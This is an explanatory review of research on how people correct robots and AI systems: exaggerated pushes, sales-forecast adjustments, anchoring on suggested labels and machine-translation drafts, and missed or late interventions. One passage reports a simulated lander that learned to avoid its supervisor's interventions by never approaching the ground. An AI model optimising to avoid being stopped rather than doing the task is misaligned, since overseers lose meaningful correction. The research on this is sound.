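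The researchers then gave these routes to a standard algorithm that assumes people are only doing the task, and it learned the true rewards better from the people who were teaching. In this experiment, though, crossing extra safe tiles carried no penalty, and each colour was either safe or dangerous. Exaggeration can still mislead a learner that has to estimate how much something matters, as with the cup. From an exaggerated push to 40 cm, a literal learner correctly learns that distance from the laptop is important, but it learns a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.

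The participants were also giving complete demonstrations, whereas a person correcting a robot may only want to protect their laptop. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that exaggeration carries its special meaning only if the actor and the observer both understand that the actor is trying to convey something. A robot that treated every large push as deliberate teaching would misinterpret people who had misjudged the weight of the arm.

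### Adjustments to computer forecasts

Companies use software to forecast sales, and planners correct the forecasts when they know about something the software doesn't account for, such as an upcoming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the corrections improved accuracy on average. Larger corrections tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward corrections were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to optimism.

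An earlier working paper on four companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), allows a closer look at gain. If the software predicts 100 sales, the planner raises this to 130 and customers buy 120, the gain is 1.5. Fildes and colleagues sorted adjustments at three manufacturers and one retailer by whether they were too small, too large or in the wrong direction, which correspond to gains between 0 and 1, above 1, and below 0:

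| Adjustments | Too small | Too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 17% | 32% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 46% | 33% | 21% |

These gains are not directly comparable with those for the cup, because the person at the desk knows where they want the cup, but a planner cannot know next month's sales. Even an unbiased planner would often overshoot by chance.

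However, chance does not explain the retailer's upward adjustments. An overshoot still improves a forecast as long as the gain is below 2. Among the retailer's upward adjustments that went too far, the median effect was to increase the error by 16 percentage points, so at least half of them had a gain above 2. Fildes and colleagues found a likely reason when they observed the planners at work. The retailer's staff often confused the forecast with a decision about how much stock to hold. A figure well above expected sales may be a reasonable amount to stock, so some of these planners may have been choosing a stock level rather than predicting sales.

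The researchers also tested whether they could correct the adjustments afterwards. One method halved every adjustment. Another, a statistical rescaling, used past data to estimate how much weight to give the software's forecast and the planner's change, with separate estimates for each company and for upward and downward adjustments. They fitted the rescaling on about 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average percentage error in the test, with extreme values removed.

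| Adjustments | Software alone | Planner's figure | Adjustment halved | Statistical rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the adjustments reduced the damage from upward ones but lost much of the benefit of downward ones. Statistical rescaling was more accurate than the planner's own figure in every row. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, it was no better on average than ignoring the planner, although its median error was lower (18.9% compared with 21.0%). A learner that assumed the same gain for upward and downward adjustments would have missed most of these differences.

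Removing the smaller half of the adjustments did not help much either, even though small adjustments were more likely to go the wrong way. At the manufacturers, 55% of the smaller upward adjustments went in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger ones. But removing small adjustments also discards the correct ones, and for downward adjustments it made the forecasts worse.

Rescaling was possible because the companies eventually found out how much they had sold. A robot never receives a record of the distance the person wanted. Fildes and colleagues also warn that if planners knew software would rescale their figures, they might lose motivation or distort the figures in advance. A person who noticed that a robot was discounting their pushes could start pushing harder, and the designers' estimate of the gain would no longer apply.

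Biased corrections may still be worth having. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts raised profitability by an average of 4.92% over automation alone. However, *Stability and Innovation in the Use of Forecasting Systems*, a case study of a single company, found that overrides took considerable effort and often only reduced accuracy.

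### Side effects

Adjusting a sales forecast changes only one number, but pushing a robot arm usually changes several features at once. When someone presses down on the arm to bring a cup closer to the table, they may also tilt the cup or pull it towards themselves. Gain measures how far the person moved the feature they meant to change, but not how much the other features changed.

The update rule from the first section cannot separate the intended change from the side effect. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and a push raises the distance from the laptop by 0.4 and the tilt of the cup by 0.1. The rule then increases the weight on tilt by a quarter as much as it increases the weight on distance, and the robot's learned objective begins to favor a tilted cup. If the person's pushes always tilt the cup the same way, the mistake grows with each correction.

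Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning and compare it with one-at-a-time learning, which assumes that each correction is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would predict how its best path would change if only the weight on distance changed, do the same for tilt, and choose the feature whose predicted change best matched the push. This calculation takes too long to do during a push, so the robot updates only the feature that changed the most, which here is distance.

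The shortcut depends on how the designers scale the features. If they measured distance in metres and tilt in degrees, a push of 0.2 metres that tilted the cup by 5 degrees would look like a correction about tilt. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling their features to have the same sensitivity. The shortcut also assumes that changing one weight mainly affects its own feature, which is less accurate when two features tend to change together.

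The researchers first compared the two methods in simulation. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how far it was from their body. When this person made perfect corrections, both methods performed identically. The researchers then added random errors and a bias that tended to pull the cup towards the person. Over 100 simulations, the person corrected the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The all-at-once robot had learned early on to come closer to the person, who then spent part of the task undoing this.

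The results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high above a table. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both were wrong, one-at-a-time learning produced weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that the robot updated only the angle whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

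Across both tasks, learning one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But it made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed. Participants had been told which method the robot was using, so some may have tried to change one feature at a time. People who don't know how their robot learns might benefit less.

### Moving the laptop instead

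Updating only one feature does not help if the robot picks the wrong one. Pulling the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. If a vase stands beside the laptop, the same push moves the arm away from both, and the robot cannot tell from that push alone which object the person was worried about.

The system of Ngui and colleagues lets the person move the laptop instead. For example, if the robot passes 10 cm from the laptop, the person can slide the laptop 20 cm further away. This changes only the laptop's position, and not the length of the robot's path, its speed or its posture, so the laptop is the obvious explanation for the edit. Scene edits can also express some preferences that no push can, such as wanting two objects on the table to stay apart.

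To learn from both kinds of correction, one version of the system describes each moment by the position of the robot's hand relative to every object. Moving the laptop left then changes this description in the same way as moving the hand right. The system learns a feature from the sequence of relative positions during the correction, assuming that the person is moving from a worse situation to a better one.

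Ngui and colleagues tested corrections on a robot that should avoid a laptop but could safely pass over a cup next to it. When they corrected the robot's path, every model they tested learned to avoid the area where both objects had originally stood, rather than the laptop alone. When they moved the laptop instead, the model based on relative positions learned something close to the correct rule. Two models that had to infer the relationships between objects learned to avoid too large an area, and an older method with too little information about the scene could not connect the preference to the laptop.

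Scene edits do not solve the problem of gain, since a person can slide a laptop too far or not far enough, just as they can when pushing the robot's arm. Scene edits also cannot convey that the robot is moving too fast or holding its arm awkwardly, so people would still need to push the robot to correct those problems. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections in their experiments themselves. They plan a user study to find out when people naturally choose to move the robot or the scene.

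## Anchoring on the existing draft or label

A person who corrects a machine has usually just seen the robot's planned path, the draft email or the suggested label, and this can change what seems right to them before they correct anything. For example, someone who would have asked for 30 cm may watch the cup pass 10 cm from the laptop and decide that 26 cm is enough. They then move the cup exactly where they now think it should go. A literal learner infers a weight of 0.8, just as it does when a person stops at 26 cm to save effort.

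Psychologists call this pull towards a value "anchoring". In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people often estimate by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

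The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, which gives a lower starting value when the small numbers come first.

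### A weighted average

A simple model of anchoring treats the correction as an average of two values:

result = a × shown value + (1 − a) × wanted value

The weight a ranges from 0, for a person unaffected by the shown value, to 1, for a person who never changes it. If a is 0.2, a person who wants 30 cm and sees 10 cm moves the cup to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 cm. The gain is 1 − a, here 0.8. The effort model from earlier produces the same corrections as this model for every starting point if a = λ / (1 + λ), so a λ of 0.25 corresponds to an a of 0.2.

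The wheel of fortune experiment gives a rough idea of how large a can be. A 55-point difference on the wheel moved the median estimate by 20 points, so a was about 0.36. With that value, both medians would be consistent with an estimate of about 34% from people who had seen no number.

The weight varies between people and tasks. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which anchoring was stronger when people were less certain of the answer, and one in which knowledgeable people were immune. The robot's 10 cm should therefore influence someone with a vague idea of a safe distance more than someone whose laptop has been ruined by spilled coffee. Increasing an already unrealistic anchor also adds less bias than increasing a realistic one by the same amount, so a constant a would overstate the effect of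 an absurd suggestion.

Labels such as "normal" and "abnormal" can't be averaged, so the weight a can instead be the probability that an annotator adopts the suggested label without using their own judgement. Otherwise, they choose the label they would have chosen alone. If that label matches the suggestion with probability p, the total probability of agreement is a + (1 − a) × p.

### Why people stop adjusting

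Lieder and colleagues argue that adjusting too little can be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor, repeatedly considers a small random change, and tends to keep whichever value is more plausible given what they know. After enough steps, the starting value would no longer matter. But each step takes time, and the number of steps that best balances time against error is very small, so the final estimate stays close to the anchor.

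Anchoring is also a trade-off between effort and error, but the effort is mental. A person who lets go of the robot's arm early can see that the cup is still too close, while an anchored person stops thinking before realizing that they would prefer the cup farther away.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) tested the theory by asking people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants studied ten earlier departure times, then made predictions in four conditions, losing points for slow answers, inaccurate answers, both or neither. In the second experiment, which had 43 people in the analysis, participants were asked before each prediction whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. That time was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus.

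As the theory predicts, people adjusted more when errors were penalized and less when time was. They moved 44% of the way from their estimated anchor to the true departure time when only errors lost them points, and 25% when only time did.

These percentages make anchoring look stronger than it was, because the departure times were partly random. Even an ideal predictor would miss the unusually early and late buses, and those misses look like too little adjustment when predictions are compared with the true times. The suggested time itself had a smaller effect, with predictions averaging 10.0 minutes after the low suggestion and 12.1 after the high one. The two buses in the researchers' sample timetable are 20 minutes apart, which would make *a* only about 0.1. The effect of the costs is better evidence for the theory, although people in a hurry may also have used the timetable less carefully.

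The theory helps explain why paying for accuracy works in some experiments and fails in others. Lieder and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which payment increased adjustment only if people knew which way to adjust. Someone correcting the cup knows it should move away from the laptop, so they may adjust further if the laptop is expensive. Someone editing an email may not know whether it should be warmer or more formal, so caring more about the result might not help.

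### Other reasons to stay close to the draft

The corrected path alone does not reveal why someone stayed close to the original. They may be saving effort. They may think the robot is better informed than they are. Or they may have learned something from its path that changed what they want. All four explanations can lead to the same 26 cm, but the learner should not always draw the same conclusion:

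| Explanation | What the person thinks of 26 cm | Weight the learner should infer |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Too close, but not worth more pushing | 1 |
| Anchoring | About right, though they would have chosen 30 cm without seeing 10 cm | 1 |
| Deferring to the robot | A good compromise, since the robot may know something | Depends on whether the robot knew anything |
| Learning from the path | Right, now that they have seen how steadily the robot carries the cup | 0.8 |

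If correcting the cup took no effort, the first person would move it to 30 cm and the second would leave it where it was.

Deference can produce the same weighted average as anchoring. Suppose the person's own best guess is 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and they assume that the designers had a reason for choosing 10 cm. If they treat the robot's figure as an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and weight each estimate by one over its variance, the robot's figure gets a weight of 0.2. The person settles on 26 cm without making a reasoning error. But in the running example, the robot passes at 10 cm only because it started with no weight on distance. Because the person trusted that figure, their correction partly reflects the robot's initial lack of information, and a literal learner would treat all of it as evidence of what the person wants.

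Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that researchers too readily call this kind of trust a bias. Collins discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted, with help from an AI system, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the system was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure. In the main part of the second experiment, the system was only around 60% accurate. When it was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring.

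Collins replies that people had good reason to follow the system because they had heard and seen that it was 85% accurate. They also did better than people working alone when the system was right. The measures that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall performance barely changed.

Collins adds that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. A review of 106 studies cited by Collins found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This could happen because people changed too much of the output of an AI that was better than them, or too little of the output of one that was worse, so the review doesn't show which error is more common.

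The objection applies to most suggestions from a model, which are often right, but not to the wheel of fortune, since a number from a wheel carries no information about Africa. One possible test is whether people rely less on a source that has made mistakes. Beck and colleagues found no drop in reliance after three wrong suggestions, though participants may not have noticed the errors.

A correction's value to a learner depends more on whether it adds information than on whether the person's decision was reasonable. An annotator who accepts a label because the model is usually right may be making a good decision, but a learner that treats the acceptance as independent confirmation counts the model's prediction twice.

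### Suggested labels

Researchers can measure the influence of a suggested label by comparing people who see it with people who don't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited several hundred crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels, such as family and friends as a reason for getting vaccinated.

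One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list labeled as coming from AI, or highlights on the answer options.

The suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and said they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those who saw none.

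A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they did, depending on the format. By the formula for labels, this corresponds to an a between 0.7 and 0.8. The weight for a single annotator is probably lower, because a majority vote magnifies an influence that everyone shares. For example, if the chance that each of five people picks a label rises from 40% to 70%, the chance that a majority picks it rises from 32% to 84%.

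The format made the most difference to unanimous decisions. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and on 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions. Some labels also became much more common. A majority of the unassisted group identified "basing decisions on data" as a motivation in 4 excerpts, compared with 19 in the group given a plain list of suggestions. A researcher using the assisted labels could therefore reach a different conclusion about why people in New York got vaccinated.

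It is less clear how much of this was anchoring. People did not finish faster with the suggestions, so they were not simply skipping work, though they may have spent less of their time on the excerpt itself. Some may have trusted the model more than themselves. Others may have learned from it, since anyone checking 20 labels is likely to overlook a few. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' characteristics from their words, annotators missed that the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was vegetarian, and a language model caught it. Some of the labels that Schroeder and colleagues' participants added may also have been improvements.

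*ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the same annotators with and without suggestions from a language model. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market, including how concerned each writer was and what they blamed for high prices. They worked alone in the first round and reviewed the model's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and there were significant changes in how often labels were used and which ones occurred together. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so differences in the comments are unlikely to explain these changes. Practice may have contributed to the higher agreement, since the assisted round came second.

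Higher agreement isn't always a loss. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and label each event normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggested segments, for 180 sessions in total. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of the annotators were faster with them.

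Annotators also agreed more when they had suggestions. But the variety of labels they used changed only slightly overall, so Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly standardised the timing of events. If an event has no exact beginning, little is lost when everyone accepts the same one. The suggestions could still introduce a bias if they regularly placed the beginning too late, because annotators who adjusted them too little would all place it too late.

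The study was not designed to rule this out. Annotations made with and without suggestions matched a human consensus equally well, but that consensus included the annotation being evaluated. The researchers also divided each video into 25-second intervals for this comparison, which could hide a shift of several seconds.

### Edited translations

Translators often correct a machine's draft. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared professional edits of drafts that differed in quality. Expert raters marked the errors, and more numerous or more serious errors raised the score. From English into German, editing lowered the score of a mid-ranked system's draft from 6.45 to 3.83 and that of a top system's draft from 3.30 to 2.98. The gap between the two shrank from 3.15 points to 0.85, or 27% of its original size. From Chinese into English, about 20% of the gap remained.

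In the weighted average model, a is the fraction of the original difference that remains after correction. The translations are consistent with an a of 0.2 to 0.3, if error scores form a linear scale, as centimetres do. But editors may also have left errors because they overlooked them or because fixing them would have taken too long, so these figures are better seen as an upper limit on anchoring.

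The amount of editing also depended on whether a human or a machine had written the draft. Editors changed 68% of the German passages from the top machine system and only 35% of those from human translators, although the human drafts had a worse error score (3.79 compared with 3.30). Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in human writing follow familiar patterns and are easier to overlook. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that editors changed an average of 43% of human-written passages across 54 languages, with large differences between languages. A learner that assumed the same value of a for every kind of draft would misread many of these edits.

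Sometimes the interface also flags possible errors in the draft. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues asked 24 professional translators to edit machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. For each language, three translators worked on plain text, and three other groups of three saw possible errors highlighted. One group's highlights came from earlier human editors, another's from a trained error detector, and the third's from the translation model's own uncertainty.

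The highlights had opposite effects in the two languages. Italian translators edited 5% of the text without highlights and 12 to 16% with them. Dutch translators edited 14% without highlights and 9 to 11% with them. Each group had only three people, so individual differences could matter a great deal, although Sarti and colleagues report that the contrast between languages was consistent across translators.

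The researchers compared the highlights with the edits of translators who had never seen them, to test whether the highlights identified real problems or merely prompted people to edit. These translators were still more likely to edit the passages that others saw highlighted than other text, by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in Italian and 1.8 to 2.6 in Dutch. For Dutch translators who could see the highlights, the factor was 2.5 to 4.3. The highlights therefore seem to have increased the amount of editing in Italian, but in Dutch they mainly changed where people edited.

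This influence could be useful, since translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted in the text. Yet most of them said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing, so asking people whether a suggestion affected them is unreliable.

People can also disregard the quality scores they are shown. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, analysed a project in which two people produced French versions of about 6,000 English passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they saw nine machine translations, each labelled with the name of its system and an automatic quality score. The translations from DeepSeek-R1, a language model, ranked only fifth on average by that score, but the final text was much closer to them than to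 any other system's, differing by about 12 edits per 100 words compared with 26 or more for the others.

Marmonier and colleagues conclude that the editors often overrode the scores. The evidence is suggestive, but DeepSeek-R1 also received the top score most often, in 24% of passages, and the editors could see its name. They may have disregarded the scores but still trusted the system's reputation. They could also have anchored on a draft's wording after choosing it.

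### The feedback loop

The edited French text then became the standard for scoring all nine systems. Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge that this favours whichever translation the editors started from. They argue that the comparison is still meaningful because the editors could see every version and borrowed from several. That safeguard is missing when people see only one draft.

Suppose a is 0.7 in the cup example, close to the estimate for majority decisions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. A person who wants the cup at 30 cm then moves it from 10 cm to only 16 cm. If the designers judge the robot by how far people move the cup, its error appears to be 6 cm but is really 20 cm. In general, the apparent error is the true error multiplied by 1 − a, so stronger anchoring makes the robot look more accurate.

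Now suppose the robot adopts each corrected path and the person corrects it again:

| Round | Robot's path | After correction | Apparent error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 16 cm | 6 cm | 20 cm |
| 2 | 16 cm | 20.2 cm | 4.2 cm | 14 cm |
| 3 | 20.2 cm | 23.1 cm | 2.9 cm | 9.8 cm |

The robot improves, because the person's wish for 30 cm has some influence in every round. But a designer who accepts any error below 5 cm would stop in the second round, with the cup still 14 cm closer to the laptop than the person wants. Progress could also end sooner if the person gets used to the new distance and stops wanting 30 cm.

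Schroeder and colleagues measured how much this affects tests of language models. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both tests, so all of the improvement came from the change in human labels.

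The experiment did not include training a new model on the assisted labels. But "basing decisions on data" appears almost five times as often in those labels as in the unassisted ones, so a model trained on them would probably suggest it more often to the next group of annotators. Their agreement would then seem to confirm that the label was right.

The usual checks may not catch anchoring. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but giving everyone the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are correct. Testing with a different model may not help much either. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 score of 0.62) more than either did with unassisted people, so labels anchored to one model would probably inflate the other's score too.

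*WhoSaidIt* avoids the problem by revealing the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own. An expert then reviews the cases where they disagree, so the model's labels can still reveal what people overlooked. But annotators must label everything from scratch, which gives up time savings like the 23% in the video study. A compromise that would take less work is to use suggestions for most of the training data and have people label a random sample without them. Designers could then test the model on that sample, and compare the sample's labels with the assisted ones to see how far the suggestions had shifted them.

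## Missed, late and needless corrections

Gain measures how far a person moves something once they have decided to move it. But someone supervising the robot first has to decide whether and when to take hold of the arm. A person with a gain of 1 can still look up too late, let the cup pass too close to the laptop, or grab the arm when the robot was about to turn away by itself.

These decisions matter because a robot is uncorrected most of the time. In ten runs past the laptop, a person might push the robot in two of them. The learner has to interpret the other eight, even if it concludes only that they contain no information.

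### No correction as approval

Many learners treat the absence of a correction as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), which develops the method from their 2020 paper, *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that a person who considers the robot's behaviour good enough will leave it alone, even if they would have done the task differently. They also assume that the person takes over as soon as the behaviour stops being good enough, fixes the problem and hands back control.

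If people behave like this, the learner can label every moment of a run. It labels the steps just before a takeover as bad and the earlier steps as good enough, and it imitates what the person did during the takeover.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a model car learning a right turn. They compared it with an older method, HG-DAgger, which learned only from the driver's actions during takeovers. The older method needed fewer of these actions to avoid collisions (223 compared with 311), but its final driving was about 60% jerkier. Most of its data was sharp recoveries, whereas the new method also learned what acceptable driving looked like from the uncorrected stretches.

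The researchers had told the driver to intervene as consistently as possible. Someone working at a desk is less reliable. They may not correct the robot because the error is below their intervention threshold, because they are reading email, or because they expect the robot to fix the error itself.

Suppose the robot passes too close to the laptop in 30% of runs, and an attentive person corrects 90% of those runs and 5% of the others. About 4% of the uncorrected runs are then too close, and a learner that treats every uncorrected run as good will be wrong about them. If the same person watches only half of the runs, this share rises to about 19%.

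Even a perfectly attentive supervisor may not reveal the whole objective. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too quickly near the ground. A learner that tried only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Similarly, a robot that leaves the cup where it is will never be pushed. The paper addresses this by keeping the learner close to its original behaviour, which helps if that behaviour was already partly useful.

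### Corrections of more and less competent robots

People may also supervise a robot differently depending on how good it seems. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could guide it to the matching hole whenever they chose. The robot was set to fail in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. In half of the planned failures it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes.

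The robot's motion also varied, which made six groups of ten. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early where the robot was going. Illegible motion first headed towards the wrong places. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus.

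The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its errors. Similarly, people with favourable views of AI missed more errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also expected people to correct the less competent robot needlessly more often. They thought legible motion would lead to earlier and more accurate decisions, but found no clear evidence that it did.

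People corrected the more competent robot earlier. When the motion was predictable, they stepped in with an average of 14% of the path remaining, compared with 5% for the less competent robot. When the motion was legible, the figures were 16% and 4%. There was no clear difference when the motion was illegible.

The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Another possible explanation is effort, since someone who has to correct most trials may let the robot carry each shape nearly all the way to the board before taking over. The statistical tests treated corrections by the same person as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

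The paper reports that missed and needless corrections also went against expectations, but the published rates do not match the number of corrections:

| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 1,440 | 480 |
| Planned successes | 480 | 1,440 |
| Failures missed, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes corrected, as published | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Corrections implied by these rates | 1,287 | 608 |
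| Corrections recorded | 1,411 | 539 |

The most likely explanation is that the labels were mixed up. The paper also gives a "false omission rate", the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, as 4.1% for the less competent robot and 7.1% for the more competent one. If these figures are instead the shares of failures that people missed, then about 59 of the 509 uncorrected trials with the less competent robot were failures (11.6%), and about 34 of the 1,381 with the more competent one (2.5%). Those percentages are close to the figures published as missed corrections. The remaining corrections would then be needless ones, at about 6% of planned successes for both robots.

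On this reading, people missed a larger share of the competent robot's errors, as the researchers had expected, and were about equally likely to correct either robot needlessly. The timing result does not depend on the labels. However, needless corrections would make up about 17% of corrections of the competent robot and 2% of corrections of the other, so if they tended to come early, they could explain part of the difference in timing.

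The recalculated figures also affect how a learner should treat uncorrected trials. The paper advises learners to rely less on the absence of a correction when the robot is highly competent. But if the labels were swapped, uncorrected trials were successes about 97% of the time with the competent robot and 88% with the less competent one. People missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, but it had far fewer failures to miss. A learner therefore needs to know how often the robot makes errors as well as how often the person notices them.

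The study found a weak link between effort and precision. The researchers measured effort by how hard and how long a person pushed, and precision by how close the shape was to its correct position and angle when the person let go. For the less competent robot, the correlation was 0.18 with predictable motion, 0.17 with illegible motion and 0.01 with legible motion. For the more competent robot, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.07.

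With samples of this size, only the two highest correlations are clearly different from zero. Effort also depends on how far the shape has to move, and a long push is not necessarily a careful one. A learner would gain little by treating forceful corrections as precise.

### What the timing can reveal

If people have reasons for correcting a robot when they do, a learner may be able to infer something from the timing. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this with data from the same task, covering 120 participants, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. They trained a neural network to predict from the robot's motion whether and when a person would first correct it.

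The network used seven features of the motion, including how directly the robot headed for the correct hole and how efficient its path was. It predicted corrections better than a version that used only efficiency, the feature most similar to a standard Boltzmann model. The researchers then removed one feature at a time and repeated the test, including progressively later corrections.

No single feature was decisive. Removing efficiency made predictions worse once the data included corrections made after 70% of the path. Whether the robot was heading directly for the hole also mattered for later corrections, but not when the data included the very last ones. Changes in the robot's velocity mattered only when the data included those last corrections, perhaps because the robot slows down as it arrives. Removing the distance to the hole improved most of the predictions, so people seem to respond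 more to how the robot is moving than to how far it has left to go.

To infer the person's goal, the learner can reverse the prediction. For each possible goal, it asks how likely a correction would have been at the moment when the person stepped in:

probability of goal, given timing and path ∝ probability of timing, given goal and path

Suppose a robot passes a vase and then turns towards a laptop. If the person grabs its arm just as it turns, the timing suggests they are worried about the laptop.

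Wang and colleagues combined the timing of a correction with where the person first took hold of the robot and which way they began to move it. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the combination located the goal better than timing or movement alone. When later corrections were included, the combination did worse than movement alone, because people often took hold of the robot when it was already near the hole.

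Timing also did not help once the learner had the position where the person let go. Participants usually released the shape very close to the correct hole, so its final position already revealed the goal. The cup's final position might not, because a person who wants it at 30 cm may let go at 26 cm. The study did not test whether timing could reveal this kind of undercorrection.

Wang and Fitzgerald learn preferences from both the correction and the moments before it, using only corrections from the first 90% of the path. Their learner can compare the corrected path with the planned one as a whole or point by point. If it also assumes that the motion got steadily worse before the person took over, it infers that having the cup at 20 cm was better than having it at 15 cm a moment later.

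Comparing the paths point by point worked much better for inferring the goal than comparing whole paths once, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.70 (zero is perfect). Assuming a steady decline before the correction better predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2 for the point-by-point method. A system that used both kinds of comparison performed about as well as the better one on each task, and did not get significantly worse with people it had not seen in training.

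Wang and Fitzgerald gave their models the correct holes during training, which a robot learning an unknown objective would not have. They also did not test whether the learned preferences improve a robot's behaviour.

### When progress stalls

The robot in these studies followed a plan, even when it was heading for the wrong place, but a robot that is still learning may hesitate or wander. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise such a robot on three simulated tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps over 24 runs. They separately trained a skilled controller for each task and used it to estimate the value of each situation, which rises as the robot gets closer to success.

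Single bad actions did not explain the takeovers. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they did not. But over the steps before a takeover, the value had usually levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a model based on recent progress:

probability of takeover = p if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and q otherwise

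V is the value, k is how many steps back the person looks, and δ is the least progress they will accept over those steps. The probability p applies when the robot has stalled, and it is higher than q. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the value has risen only from 0.40 to 0.42 over those k steps, the person takes over with probability p, even if the robot's latest action was good.

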